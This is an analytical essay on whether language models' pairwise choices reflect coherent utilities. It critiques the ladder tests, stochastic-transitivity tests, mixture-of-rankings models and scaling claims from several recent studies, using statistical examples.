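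A rough calculation shows how much this matters. At temperature 0, repeating a question should give the same answer, so a curve depends on 14 answers, one for each step in each order. Suppose a model gets 2.7% of these wrong at random. Then about 68% of its curves contain no error, and somewhat more pass, because an error next to the point where the model switches sides may do no harm. The observed 59.5% is lower than this, but not by nearly as much as the headline contrast suggests. (A chooser that answered all 14 questions by coin flip would pass 3% of the time.)

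Individual models differ a lot from this estimate. GPT-5.4 without reasoning answers correctly 99.0% of the time within ladders. Random errors at that rate would leave about 87% of its curves intact, but only 41.3% pass. This gap is much better evidence of inconsistency than the average is. Ministral-3B's curves pass more often than expected, at 58.2% instead of 26%. Either it makes fewer errors against outside statements than within ladders, or many of its curves pass for reasons unrelated to the order of the steps.

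A few of the paper's numbers are inconsistent, though not in ways that change the overall result. A chart caption gives 58.1% for curves that never fall and 78.5% for curves with a significant rise, instead of 59.5% and 77.2%. Both match the average without the reasoning version of Opus 4.6, and the limitations section likewise mentions 15 configurations, so these numbers probably date from an earlier draft. The accuracies within ladders average 97.4%, which the paper also reports as 97.3%. The audit section reports that 119 ladders passed both the sorting test and one other test, but only 109 passed the sorting test.

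### Good predictions of uneven curves

Ajayi and colleagues also tested whether the step number helps to predict choices in held-out pairs. For each ladder, they set aside 20% of the pairs and fitted a simple model to the rest:

P(the model picks the ladder outcome) = σ(k + β(t − 4) + γ_c)

Here σ is the logistic function, t is the step number, k is a constant, β describes how much each step up helps, and γ_c describes how easy comparison statement c is to beat. They scored the predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen answer in favour of the ladder outcome had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen answer against it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

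The average AUC is 91.8%, but the right baseline is higher than 50%. Some comparison statements are easy to beat at every step and others are hard, so γ_c alone can predict many answers. To measure this baseline, the researchers shuffled the step numbers within each ladder, refitted the model and scored it again, 200 times per ladder. The average AUC with shuffled steps is 66.4%.

A forecaster can reach an AUC of 67% without knowing anything about the order of the ladder. Suppose that, at every step, the ladder's outcomes beat half of the comparison statements two-thirds of the time and the other half one-third of the time. A forecaster who knows only which statement is in the pair ranks a randomly chosen answer in favour of the outcome above a randomly chosen answer against it with probability 4/9, and ties them with probability 4/9. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 4/9 + 2/9, or 67%.

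The step numbers therefore add about 25 points to the AUC. The improvement over shuffled steps is statistically significant in 95.1% of ladders, so the models respond to the steps even though their curves often fall. Mazeika and colleagues compared their accuracy only with that of random answers, which is easier to beat than the shuffled baseline used here.

GLM-4.5 Base is the clearest example of good prediction alongside poor ordering. It is a base model, trained only to continue text and not yet to act as an assistant. Its AUC is 79.4%, compared with 59.2% for shuffled steps, and the step number significantly improves the predictions for 99% of its ladders. Yet only 10.1% of its curves never fall. This can happen when a curve has win rates such as 30%, 40%, 38%, 50%, 60%, 58% and 70%. A steadily rising line predicts them well, but the curve fails the main test because of two small dips.

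The 10.1% is hard to compare with the other scores, though. Ajayi and colleagues scored this model by its word probabilities, while the others had to answer "A" or "B". If they used the probabilities directly, neighbouring steps would almost never tie, and a curve would fail if it dipped by a tenth of a percentage point. The other models produce many exact ties, which pass. An appendix gives a strong trend in the wrong direction as the reason for the low score, but that can't be right if 87.4% of the curves rise significantly.

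MINT concludes from the GLM-4.5 result that base models are mixtures of many possible personas, and that later training selects among them. The result is compatible with that view, but the difference in scoring is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap.

Across all 16 configurations, the share of curves that never fall has a correlation of 0.81 with the AUC. Without GLM-4.5 Base, the correlation is 0.64. Models whose choices are easier to predict tend to have fewer curves that fall, so predictive success is some evidence of orderly choices. But the relationship is loose enough to allow large exceptions, such as GPT-5.4 without reasoning, which has more falling curves than its AUC of 91.3% would suggest.

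### Falls by chance

A perfectly coherent chooser can also fail the test. Suppose it picks step 4 over a comparison statement 50% of the time and step 5 over the same statement 55% of the time. With 20 independent answers for each, step 5 wins less often than step 4 in about 32% of experiments. If the true rates rose by five points at each of the six steps up, at most about a tenth of the observed curves would pass.

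Steeper curves have the same problem. Ajayi and colleagues give a curve that rises from 10% to 90% as an example of a pass. If its values were the true rates and each were estimated from 20 independent answers, the estimated curve would fail more than half the time.

At temperature 0, however, the answers are far from independent. Without randomness, a win rate can only be 0% or 100%, or 50% if the answer depends on the order of the options. The gradual chooser would then lose at the low steps, win at the high ones, and pass the test. Random sampling is therefore a poor explanation for the falls in this study.

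However, temperature 0 can make a trivial difference look large. Suppose a model prefers steps 4, 5 and 6 to some statement by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 logits, but an awkward phrase in step 5 lowers its value by 0.4 logits, to −0.1. At temperature 1, the model would pick the three steps over the statement 52%, 48% and 62% of the time. At temperature 0, it would pick them 100%, 0% and 100% of the time. If the model also prefers step 5 to step 4 in a direct comparison, its preferences are inconsistent, but only slightly.

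Many models' answers vary somewhat even at temperature 0, especially if they write out their reasoning first, so some falls could still come from chance on nearly tied pairs. Ajayi and colleagues define two measures that would help, but they don't report results for either. One resamples the answers to estimate how often a curve would pass, and the other counts only falls too large to be sampling noise.

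They report how well the best-fitting curve that never changes direction matches each set of win rates. On average, it accounts for 93.2% of the variation, which suggests that most falls briefly interrupt a general trend. They also acknowledge that some neighbouring steps may be too similar for the models to tell apart, in which case a fall would reflect the choice of steps more than the model's preferences.

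Sampling temperature can greatly affect the results of this kind of test. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tests nine frontier models as agents in simulated moral dilemmas, and one of its requirements is that a model's verdict responds consistently as the stakes rise. It reports that changing the temperature alone can change the rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points.

The statistical tests in the ladder study have the opposite problem, because they treat repeated answers as independent. Suppose a ladder outcome wins only at step 7, and only in one of the two orders. Asking each order ten times gives 10 wins out of 20 at that step, which the trend test counts as overwhelming evidence of a rise. But if each question were asked once, there would be only one win, and it would land on the top step by chance one time in seven. The share of curves with a significant rise,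 77.2%, is therefore probably too high.

### Flat curves always pass

A curve that stays at 0% or 100% never falls, so it passes. For example, a model that would rather prevent a famine than give one person ten minutes of any kind of happiness will pick the famine relief at all seven steps. These choices are coherent, but they don't show whether the model can keep the steps in order. A model that always answers "A" would also pass every time, with a flat curve at 50%.

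Easy comparisons can therefore inflate this score, just as they inflate held-out accuracy. A researcher could raise the score by choosing comparison statements that are far better or far worse than anything on the ladders.

The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that this matters in practice. With reasoning, it has the highest share of curves that never fall (80.1%) but the lowest share that rise significantly (58.0%). At least 22.1% of its curves therefore pass without a significant rise, which is more than a quarter of its passes. If its repeated answers were identical, these curves would be completely flat, because the trend test would have detected even one changed answer.

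Ajayi and colleagues note that the average win rates of Opus 4.6 hardly change from step 1 to step 7. Its AUC with shuffled steps is also the highest in the study, at about 76% both with and without reasoning, so its choices depend unusually strongly on which statement the ladder outcome is paired with.

These results don't show that Opus 4.6 is incoherent. Of its curves, 80.1% never fall and 58.0% rise significantly, so at least 38.1% must do both. That means between 66% and 100% of its rising curves never fall. GLM-4.5 Hybrid without reasoning has nearly the same headline score, 79.5%, but at least 58.6% of its curves both rise significantly and never fall, so its score is better evidence that it keeps the steps in order. Flat curves don't change the verdict on GLM-4.5 Base, because at most 12% of its rising curves never fall.

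The same pattern appears across the whole study. The share of curves that never fall correlates at −0.54 with the share that rise significantly, so configurations that respond more visibly to the steps tend to score worse. Flat curves would produce such a correlation, but 16 configurations from a few families are too few to be sure of the cause.

Flat curves may also explain some of the differences between subjects. Among models answering without reasoning, 68% of curves about life and species never fall, compared with 38% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise alone would affect all subjects equally, and suggest that the models reproduce disagreements about freedom and religion in their training data. But noise affects close pairs more than lopsided ones. If outcomes about life and species usually win or lose by a wide margin, their curves will be flatter and less likely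 to fall. The comparison also uses few ladders, with four about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

### When is a fall a contradiction?

MINT describes a failure as a cycle in which a model prefers step 4 to step 3, step 3 to the comparison statement, and the statement to step 4. Such a cycle requires the win rate against the statement to fall from above 50% at step 3 to below 50% at step 4. If step 3 wins 95% of the time and step 4 wins 75%, the curve fails the test, but there is no cycle because the model still prefers both steps to the statement.

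The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* allows such a fall. Suppose step 3 has a mean utility 1.0 above the comparison statement's, with a combined noise of 1. It wins with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If step 4 has a mean 1.2 above the statement's but a combined noise of 1.5, it wins with probability Φ(0.8), or 79%, despite its higher mean. The model cannot produce a fall across the 50% line, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more often than not. Falls across that line are therefore much stronger evidence against a single utility scale, but the ladder study reports only a total that combines them with milder ones.

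*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* uses a looser rule. A model may change its verdict once as the stakes rise, but it may not switch back. Ajayi and colleagues similarly call a curve erratic if the favoured option changes more than once, but they don't report how many curves are erratic.

Models' preferences seem more orderly when the improvements are numerical. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests models on choices between portfolios and finds that they uniformly respect stochastic dominance, meaning they favour a portfolio that is at least as likely as the other to reach any given payoff, and more likely to reach some. When the researchers gradually turn one portfolio into another, the log-odds of the model's choice also change smoothly and in one direction. But when two options are nearly identical, models tend to favour the option in one position.

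These results don't contradict the ladder study, because a direct choice between a better and a worse portfolio resembles a comparison within a ladder, where models also do well. The smooth change in log-odds is more informative, because it suggests that some of the falls at temperature 0 might look small if one measured the probabilities behind the answers. But portfolios differ in amounts of money, whereas the ladders describe happiness, freedom and politics in words, so models may also have more orderly preferences about money.

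## Can a single noisy ranking explain the choices?

Strong and weak stochastic transitivity extend transitivity to agents whose answers vary. A model violates the strong condition if it usually prefers one step of Ajayi and colleagues' ladders to the step below it, but picks the higher step over some comparison statement less often than it picks the lower one. It also violates the weak condition if the win rate against that statement drops from above 50% for the lower step to below 50% for the higher one.

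### Transitivity when answers vary

Let p(x, y) be the probability that a chooser picks x over y, and take three outcomes for which p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both at least 50%. There are three common conditions on the remaining pair:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires p(x, z) to be at least 50%.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the smaller of p(x, y) and p(y, z).
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the larger of the two.

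If p(x, y) is 70% and p(y, z) is 80%, the three conditions require p(x, z) to be at least 50%, 70% and 80%.

The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models satisfy weak stochastic transitivity because they give each item a single score, and the item with the higher score wins more often (Toyoda, 2026, *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*).

The strong condition follows if the noise is also independent and equally large for every outcome. The difference between two noise terms then has the same distribution in every pair, so the choice probability depends only on the gap between the means:

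p(x, y) = F(μx − μy)

where F is an increasing function with F(0) = 50%. The gap between x and z is the sum of the gaps between x and y and between y and z. Neither of those is negative, so their sum is at least as large as either one, and so is the probability that F assigns to it. With normal noise and a combined standard deviation of 1, gaps of 0.5 and 0.8 give 69% and 79%, and the total gap of 1.3 gives 90%.

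### A test on seven models

Chawla and colleagues used the strong condition to test whether one noisy ranking could explain the choices of seven open-weight language models. They prepared four tasks with 50 items each. Two tasks have right answers. One asks which of two US cities has more people, and the other asks which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. The third task asks which of two jokes is funnier. The fourth uses dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment on how self-driving cars should act in an unavoidable collision, and asks which of two people the car should sacrifice.

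Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in a task, in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels. For the jokes, two of the wordings told the model it was a professional comedian. Chawla and colleagues left out cities whose populations were within 3,000 of another listed city's, since census estimates can't reliably separate them.

To measure violations, they rank the items by Borda count, which is an item's average win rate against all the others. For each triad x, y, z in that order, the shortfall is the number of points by which p(x, z) is below the larger of p(x, y) and p(y, z), or zero if it isn't lower. If p(x, y) is 70%, p(y, z) is 80% and p(x, z) is 65%, the shortfall is 15 points. The test statistic is the average shortfall over all 19,600 triads.

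Sampling noise alone produces some shortfalls, so the test needs a baseline. Chawla and colleagues assume the win probability in a pair is a non-decreasing function of the difference between the two Borda counts, and they fit the shape of that function to the data. They then simulate 1,000 datasets from the fitted probabilities and check how often the average shortfall is as large as the one they observed.

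The test rejected the single ranking in nearly every combination of model and task, though the paper doesn't list the exceptions. In one example from the Moral Machine, GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favours sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Wording and order could cause such patterns, so the researchers repeated the test for each of the eight combinations of the two. The average shortfall exceeded the baseline in all eight.

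This control works better for wording than for order. With a fixed order, the item that comes earlier in the list always appears first, so each item can appear first against some opponents and second against others. Suppose the list runs z, x, y, the model's utilities put x 0.5 logits above y and y 1.5 above z, and the first option gets a bonus of 1 logit. The model then picks x over y 82% of the time, y over z 62%, and x over z 73%. One ranking and a constant pull towards the first position are therefore enough to put the rate for x over z 9 points below the rate for x over y.

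The test on the pooled data doesn't have this problem. If the pull is constant, the average over both orders is still an increasing function of the utility gap, so the strong condition holds. A constant pull therefore can't explain the rejections in the pooled data, but position effects may contribute to the size of the violations in the separate conditions.

The baseline is also narrower than "any single ranking", because equal utility gaps don't always produce equal gaps in Borda count. For a Thurstonian chooser with equal noise and a spread-to-noise ratio of 3, two items with utilities of 0 and 1, in units of that noise, differ by 12 points in Borda count, and the better one wins 76% of the time. Two items at 4 and 6 differ by 8 points, but the better one wins 92% of the time. No non-decreasing function of the Borda gap fits both pairs, so the significance levels are approximate. This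 mismatch probably didn't cause the large violations, because such a chooser has no true shortfalls, and any observed in its choices would shrink towards zero with more samples.

### When some outcomes are noisier than others

Chawla and colleagues conclude that "no single preference utility, however noisy" can explain the inconsistencies, but their argument requires equal noise. They count the model in *Utility Engineering* among those that must satisfy the strong condition, although Mazeika and colleagues fit that model with a separate variance for each outcome.

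Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. The Thurstonian formula gives

p(x, y) = Φ(0.5 / √9.01) = 57%

p(y, z) = Φ(0.5 / √0.02) = 99.98%

p(x, z) = Φ(1 / √9.01) = 63%

The strong condition requires p(x, z) to be at least 99.98%, and it falls 37 percentage points short. The choices still follow a single ranking, with x first, y second and z third, and the higher-ranked outcome wins most of the time in every pair. The condition fails because the utility of x varies so much that x often loses to both y and z.

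Unequal noise can't produce every pattern. The combined noise of two outcomes behaves like a distance, so the combined noise for x and z can't exceed the sum of the combined noise for x and y and for y and z. The utility gap between x and z divided by their combined noise is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the same ratios for the other two pairs, which makes the probabilities moderately transitive. The example satisfies this condition, since 63% is above 57%. He and Natenzon (2023) show that moderate transitivity is the only testable implication of a class of models that divide a utility difference by a distance, including some with correlated noise.

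The rejection therefore counts against scales with the same noise for every outcome, such as the Bradley–Terry model or the version of Thurstone's model in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. Only violations of the moderate or weak condition would count against the more flexible scale in *Utility Engineering*. GPT-OSS 20B's choice between the athlete, the executive and the old woman is a weak violation, because the model chooses each of the three over one of the others more often than not. But this is a single triad that the researchers chose as an illustration. Their appendix lists weak violations among its measures, but the results table covers only the strong shortfall and a statistic based on products of the three probabilities.

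### A mixture of rankings

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model holds several rankings, each of them coherent, and that each answer comes from one of them. They compare the model to a parliament, trained on text by millions of people with incompatible values. The probability of picking i over j is then

P(i ≻ j) = Σₖ πₖ Pₖ(i ≻ j)

where πₖ is the share of answers that come from ranking k, and Pₖ is the Bradley–Terry probability under that ranking, with an allowance for random answers.

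A mixture of just two rankings can violate the strong condition. If 60% of answers follow the order x, y, z and 40% follow y, z, x, then x beats y 60% of the time, y always beats z, and x beats z 60% of the time. A mixture of three rankings can produce a cycle. If the orders (x, y, z), (y, z, x) and (z, x, y) each account for a third of answers, then x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each two-thirds of the time. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

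The researchers allowed up to five rankings and used a prior that favours fewer. They report an effective number of rankings, which is 2 if two rankings have equal shares and close to 1 if one of them dominates. The table sets these numbers beside the violations. The second column averages the excess shortfall over the models, using each model's median across the eight conditions. (Half-lives have only six models in that column.)

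| Task | Average excess shortfall | Effective number of rankings | Models with exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | 6.3 points | 1.00 to 4.89 | 1 of 7 |
| Half-lives | 4.1 points | 1.00 to 4.48 | 3 of 7 |
| Jokes | 2.7 points | 1.00 to 3.49 | 2 of 7 |
| City populations | 2.3 points | 1.00 to 4.86 | 2 of 7 |

One ranking is enough in eight of the 28 combinations. The clearest case is Google's Gemma 4 31B, which spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals on the Moral Machine. Explaining the answers of the many people who took part in the same experiment takes about 2.6 rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, resembles Gemma 4's (a rank correlation of 0.68). Another, with 26%, favours doctors, executives and people who obey the law over children and pregnant women. But Gemma 4 31B also needs more than one ranking for the jokes, about three.

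Yet the test for violations also rejected a single ranking for Gemma 4 31B on the Moral Machine, with an excess shortfall of 3.3 points. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the excess is 7.7 points, one of the largest in the study, but the mixture again needs only one ranking. Something other than multiple rankings must cause these violations, perhaps unequal noise or position effects within a fixed order. Across the 27 combinations with both figures, the excess shortfall correlates only weakly with the effective number of rankings (about 0.31).

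Some of the higher estimates are also doubtful. Those for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the Moral Machine and OLMo 3 7B on city populations are close to the limit of five rankings, and in simulations the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. The paper also flags four of the fits because the sampling algorithm did not converge properly.

### Does the mixture predict better?

A mixture has more parameters than a single ranking, so it should fit the data better whether or not the extra rankings are real. To account for this, Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups, held out each group in turn, and predicted its choice frequencies from the other four. They compared a standard Bradley–Terry ranking, a Bradley–Terry ranking that allows for random answers, and the mixture.

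The mixture matched or beat both single rankings in most combinations of model and task. The gains were largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine, and there was little or no gain on city populations and jokes. The paper reports the sizes of these gains only as points on a chart, measured in mean squared error, which doesn't translate directly into accuracy. For example, if a model picks one item 80% of the time, changing the prediction from 60% to 75% cuts the squared error from 0.04 to 0.0025 without changing the predicted winner.

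The models need about 2.3 rankings on average for city populations and 2.4 for half-lives, but the mixture's gains were small or absent for the cities. Finding several rankings is therefore weak evidence that they improve predictions, although Chawla and colleagues write that the mixture helps exactly where the data have the structure it describes.

The comparison also leaves out the most relevant alternative, the Thurstonian scale in *Utility Engineering*, which gives each item its own variance. With 50 items, that scale has 98 free parameters, compared with 49 for a single ranking and 254 for a mixture of five. Nobody has yet shown that the mixture predicts these choices better than the scale does. The two can be hard to tell apart, because rankings that disagree about only one outcome have much the same effect as a single ranking in which that outcome is very noisy. In both examples above,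 x is sometimes above the other two outcomes and sometimes below them. The mixture gave probabilities of 60%, 100% and 60%, and the unequal noise gave 57%, 99.98% and 63%.

### Contradictions about facts

A city has only one population, so conflicting values can't explain a model's contradictions about it. But violations on city populations are nearly as large on average as those on jokes, and violations on half-lives are larger.

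DeepSeek-R1 14B's contradictions tend to involve particular cities. Denver is the 19th largest city in the country, but two of the model's rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, put it third. The ranking with the most weight puts it 41st. Triads that include Denver violate the strong condition 13.8% of the time, compared with an average of 5.7%. (An appendix gives a violation rate of 42% for the same model and task, without explaining the difference.) Qwen 2.5 14B shows the same pattern with Louisville.

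A scale with a separate variance for each city could represent much of this by giving Denver a very noisy utility, but the two explanations predict slightly different win rates. If Denver is third in 41% of answers and 41st in the rest, it should beat every city between those ranks about 41% of the time, whatever that city's size. If the noise is normally distributed instead, Denver's win rate should rise gradually as its opponents get smaller.

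Chawla and colleagues attribute the multiple rankings to confusion in the factual tasks and to plural values in the moral ones. This is plausible, but the fitted mixture looks the same whether the cause is confusion or plural values. A model might, for instance, be unsure what a joke means or how to interpret a description of a pedestrian. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent evidence about what the rankings represent.

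### Choices that no mixture fits

Mixtures have limits too. Any ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. If p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both high, many of the rankings must do both, so every mixture satisfies

p(x, y) + p(y, z) − p(x, z) ≤ 1

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) note that probabilities of 100%, 100% and 50% satisfy the weak condition, but no mixture produces them. They also note that a mixture can produce probabilities of 60%, 60% and 40%, even though these violate the weak condition.

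They tested both conditions on five models run without reasoning, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The models compared pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows or a runner taking a shortcut in a marathon, and chose the morally worse one. Each act violates one of seven moral principles, such as fairness or loyalty. The researchers used six sets of seven descriptions and presented every pair within a set in both orders, which gave 60 choice sets, one for each combination of model, description set and order. They read the choice probabilities directly from the models' outputs, so there was no sampling noise.

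A single ranking in the weak sense fits 36 of the 60 sets (60%), whereas coin flips would produce a transitive pattern over seven items just 0.24% of the time. Only 13 of the 60 sets fit any mixture of rankings. Chawla and colleagues' mixture and the Thurstonian scale with unequal variances both amount to probability distributions over rankings, so neither could exactly reproduce the other 47 sets.

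The test checks whether each set meets the condition exactly and doesn't measure how badly a set fails. For example, probabilities of 99%, 99% and 97% fail by one percentage point. Each set also contains only one order of each pair, and a strong bias towards the first or second position can violate the mixture condition even if the model has a single ranking.

A set can also pass because the model favors the option in a particular position. If the pairs were built from a fixed list, a model that always picked the first option would appear to have a perfect ranking, and swapping the options in each pair would reverse it. One of Grok's sets comes close to this. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set, swapping the order of the options changed the ranking or the pattern of violations.

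When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over both orders and all six sets, four of the five models satisfied both conditions. They regard this as an artefact, because for three of those four models the averaged ranking matches none of the separate rankings. An average of mixtures is always a mixture, so averaging can create a pass on the mixture condition but never remove one. But averaging over the two orders also removes position effects, which is a good reason to do it. The paper doesn't report averages over the two orders within each set, which would help to show whether the passes are an artefact or result from removing position effects.

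### What a violation costs in accuracy

Violations of the strong condition needn't reduce held-out accuracy. If the weak condition holds throughout, a single ranking matches the majority label for every pair that isn't tied. In the example with unequal noise, the ranking x, y, z places the more frequent winner higher in all three pairs, despite the 37-point shortfall.

This can happen across a whole list. For example, a chooser might pick the better of two neighbours in a 50-item ranking 94.5% of the time, with the rate falling by half a percentage point for each further step between the items, to 70.5% for the first against the last. This chooser would be odd, since it is most decisive about the most similar items. All 19,600 triads violate the strong condition, and the average shortfall is about 9 points, roughly the largest excess that Chawla and colleagues found for any model. With enough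 samples, a single ranking would still predict the majority choice in every pair.

A statistically significant excess can also be very small. Qwen 3.6 35B has a significant excess on city populations, but it averages only 0.02 points. About 20 of the 19,600 triads could produce that if each had a shortfall of 20 points. Violations of the weak condition do reduce accuracy, but a fairly disordered set of preferences can contain few cycles, as the tier chooser showed.

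Passing a test for violations doesn't show that a model's choices are transitive, since the data may be too sparse to reveal the violations. Toyoda therefore uses a test that assumes the weak condition fails and requires enough evidence to reject that assumption. With 20 answers per pair and a 5% significance level, the best outcome in every triad must beat the worst at least 15 times out of 20. Lists of several hundred outcomes will usually contain triads whose outcomes are too closely matched to meet this standard. The test also requires answers for every pair, whereas Mazeika and colleagues asked about only 7% of pairs.

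## What does accuracy that rises with model scale show?

Mazeika and colleagues claim that language models develop coherent values as they grow larger. Their argument has two premises: a fitted utility scale predicts the choices of larger models more accurately, and choices that are easier to predict are more coherent.

Predictability also depends on how far apart the outcomes are and how sharply a model answers, so the second premise is false as a general rule. It might still hold for this comparison. Every model was tested on the same 500 outcomes, so any rise in accuracy must come from some difference between the models, possibly in coherence.

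### What the chart calls scale

The paper uses "scale", "size" and "capability" almost interchangeably, but its chart plots accuracy against MMLU scores. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, both on the paper's list of models, have the same number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Llama 3.3 came out about 17 months later and scores far higher on MMLU. Meta trained it on more text and changed its post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If the newer model's choices are easier to predict, its size can't be the reason.

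Parameter count, MMLU score, model generation and post-training tend to advance together across the list, so the chart can't separate their effects. Every model on the list is a chat model, so the chart also can't show what happens without post-training.

Some of the models belong to the same family, such as the seven Qwen2.5 models, which have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A steady rise in accuracy within that family would be better evidence for an effect of size than the overall correlation of 0.756, which mixes families and generations. The correlation is also imprecise. Even if the 23 models were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.50 to 0.89, and the uncertainty is probably greater because some of them share a developer and training data.

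### Higher accuracy from the same ranking

Accuracy may rise with scale simply because larger models give less noisy answers. Suppose a small model and a large one rank all 500 outcomes identically, but the large one's answers contain a third as much noise. If the small model picks the kayak over the $10 in 69% of its answers, the large one picks it in 93%. If the small model's spread-to-noise ratio is 1, the large one's is 3, and by the arctan formula the best possible accuracy on single answers rises from 75% to 90%.

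The effect is smaller in the original study, which uses the majority of twenty answers as the label for each pair. With these labels, the same change in the ratio raises the best accuracy from 91% to 97%. Sharpness alone could explain a much larger rise only if the weakest models answered almost at random. A perfectly ordered chooser with a ratio of 0.2 scores about 70% against majority labels, and its average confidence is about 61%, barely above the random respondent's 58.7%. A small model with these two scores might have the same ranking as GPT-4o but follow it only weakly. That explanation would fail for a small model with 70% accuracy and 80% confidence, because a perfectly ordered chooser with that much confidence would score above 90%.

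MMLU correlates more strongly with decisiveness (0.873) than with accuracy (0.756), as we would expect if more decisive answers explained much of the rise in accuracy. Anyone with the data behind the charts could check this by computing the correlation between accuracy and decisiveness across the 23 models. If it is about 0.87, the correlation between accuracy and MMLU falls close to zero once we hold decisiveness constant.

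Sharper answers may in turn come from better understanding. The list of outcomes includes an interest rate rise by the Federal Reserve, an essay on Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* and ten terabytes of cloud storage. A model with half a billion parameters may have learned little about what these involve, so its answers could easily vary from one comparison to the next. MMLU tests knowledge of economics, philosophy and computing, among other subjects, so models with high scores should answer such questions more consistently. The small model might favour low inflation as reliably as the large one but not have learned how higher interest rates affect it.

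Better formatting can also make larger models look more decisive if researchers count unusable replies as half votes. Accuracy can also rise because larger models are less affected by the order of the options. Suppose a small model answers "A" in both orders on 30% of pairs, which produces ties, and a large model does so on 5%. Suppose also that a scale predicts 95% of the other pairs correctly for both models. If ties count as half right, accuracy rises from about 82% for the small model to 93% for the large one. If researchers drop ties, it is 95% for both. This explanation weakens the original claim less than the formatting one does, because a model whose answers depend more on content and less on position has become more consistent in an important respect.

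Finally, larger models may have learned more about what people generally consider good or bad. Almost any large collection of text describes an asteroid strike as a catastrophe and a fall in global poverty as welcome. A model that bases its answers on these common judgments will rank the outcomes in roughly the same order every time. That would also explain why the fitted utilities of larger models resemble each other.

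Language models can apparently use such knowledge to produce several orderly but very different sets of preferences on request. In one experiment, the group had a language model answer forced-choice questions as a named politician, with prompts that began, for example, "You are Joe Biden." The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, which is possible only if both sets of utilities are very stable. Those of Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13.

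This weakens the paper's further claim that orderly choices show more than parroting, because a model can describe a consistent point of view without holding it in any deeper sense. It doesn't count against calling the choices coherent, since coherence here means only that they fit one ordering.

### What sharper answers can't produce

A good reply to the argument about sharpness is that arbitrary choices don't become more predictable when they become firmer. A chooser that settles each pair by a coin flip and then never changes its answer has an average confidence of 100% and a held-out accuracy of 50%.

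Real models presumably fall in between. Suppose a model's leaning on each pair is the sum of two parts: the difference between two utilities, and a quirk of that pair, which no utility scale can predict. Lowering the temperature magnifies both parts equally. If both are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the best utility scale can't exceed 75% accuracy, however sharp the answers are. For accuracy to reach GPT-4o's 92.0%, the standard deviation of the utility differences must be about 3.9 times that of the quirks, and higher still if sampling noise or errors in the fit also lower accuracy.

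If a weaker model answers firmly but its choices fit a single ordering only 75% of the time, GPT-4o's higher accuracy shows that its choices follow one ordering more closely. If accuracy rises with model scale by more than firmer answers could explain, the excess is good evidence of a more stable ordering, at least among outcomes of clearly different value.

Defenders can also deny that sharpness is a rival explanation. If someone picks the kayak on one occasion and the $10 on the next, we would naturally say they have no settled preference between the two. On this view, decisiveness is part of coherence, and the original claim itself predicts a higher spread-to-noise ratio. This is a reasonable use of "coherence", but it implies that anyone could make a model more coherent by lowering its sampling temperature. Defenders would then have to say that coherence belongs to a model at a particular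 setting, such as the temperature of 1.0 in the original study.

The falling cycle rate also supports the claim, but it adds little to the accuracy figures. The rate can fall just because answers become more decisive, dropping from 13% to 3% of triads when the spread-to-noise ratio rises from 1 to 3. A low rate rules out choices that are firm but arbitrary, though high accuracy already does that.

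The linear probes are more independent evidence. To train one, the group gave a model the description of a single outcome, recorded its activations in one layer, and fitted a linear function that turns them into a mean and a variance for that outcome's utility. The input contains no second option, so whatever the probe finds must come from the description. The probes are more accurate in later layers. In large models, their accuracy is close to that of the direct fit, which suggests that these models represent something like the value of an outcome before comparing it with anything.

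However, probes have more freedom in larger models, because a linear probe has an adjustable weight for every activation in the layer. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has 896 activations per layer and Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192, and both numbers exceed the 500 outcomes on the list. In principle, a probe with that many weights can assign almost any set of utilities to 500 familiar outcomes. It would then predict new pairs of these outcomes about as well as the direct fit does, even if the activations contained nothing that resembles value. Probes on small models clearly don't match the direct fit, but wider layers may be one reason why probes on large models come closer to it.

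A test on outcomes absent from the probe's training data would remove this doubt. Even then, the probe might be detecting a representation of how pleasant a text sounds, or of how most people would rate the event. To show that the model's choices depend on this representation, researchers would have to alter the activations and check whether the choices change.

### Later comparisons between models

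Ajayi and colleagues used their ladders of improved outcomes to look for an effect of scale, and found no sign that coherence increases steadily with capability. Their best comparison within one model family uses three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, each with and without reasoning before the answer.

| GPT-5.4 version | Curves that never fall, no reasoning | Curves that never fall, reasoning | Correct within ladders, no reasoning | Correct within ladders, reasoning |
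|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 95.8% | 98.5% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 99.0% | 99.4% |

The share of curves that never fall rises from Nano to Mini and then drops for the largest version, in both modes. But the share of correct answers in direct comparisons between two steps of a ladder rises with each increase in size. Larger versions are therefore more accurate at recognising which of two similar outcomes is better, but this improvement doesn't always carry over to comparisons with unrelated statements.

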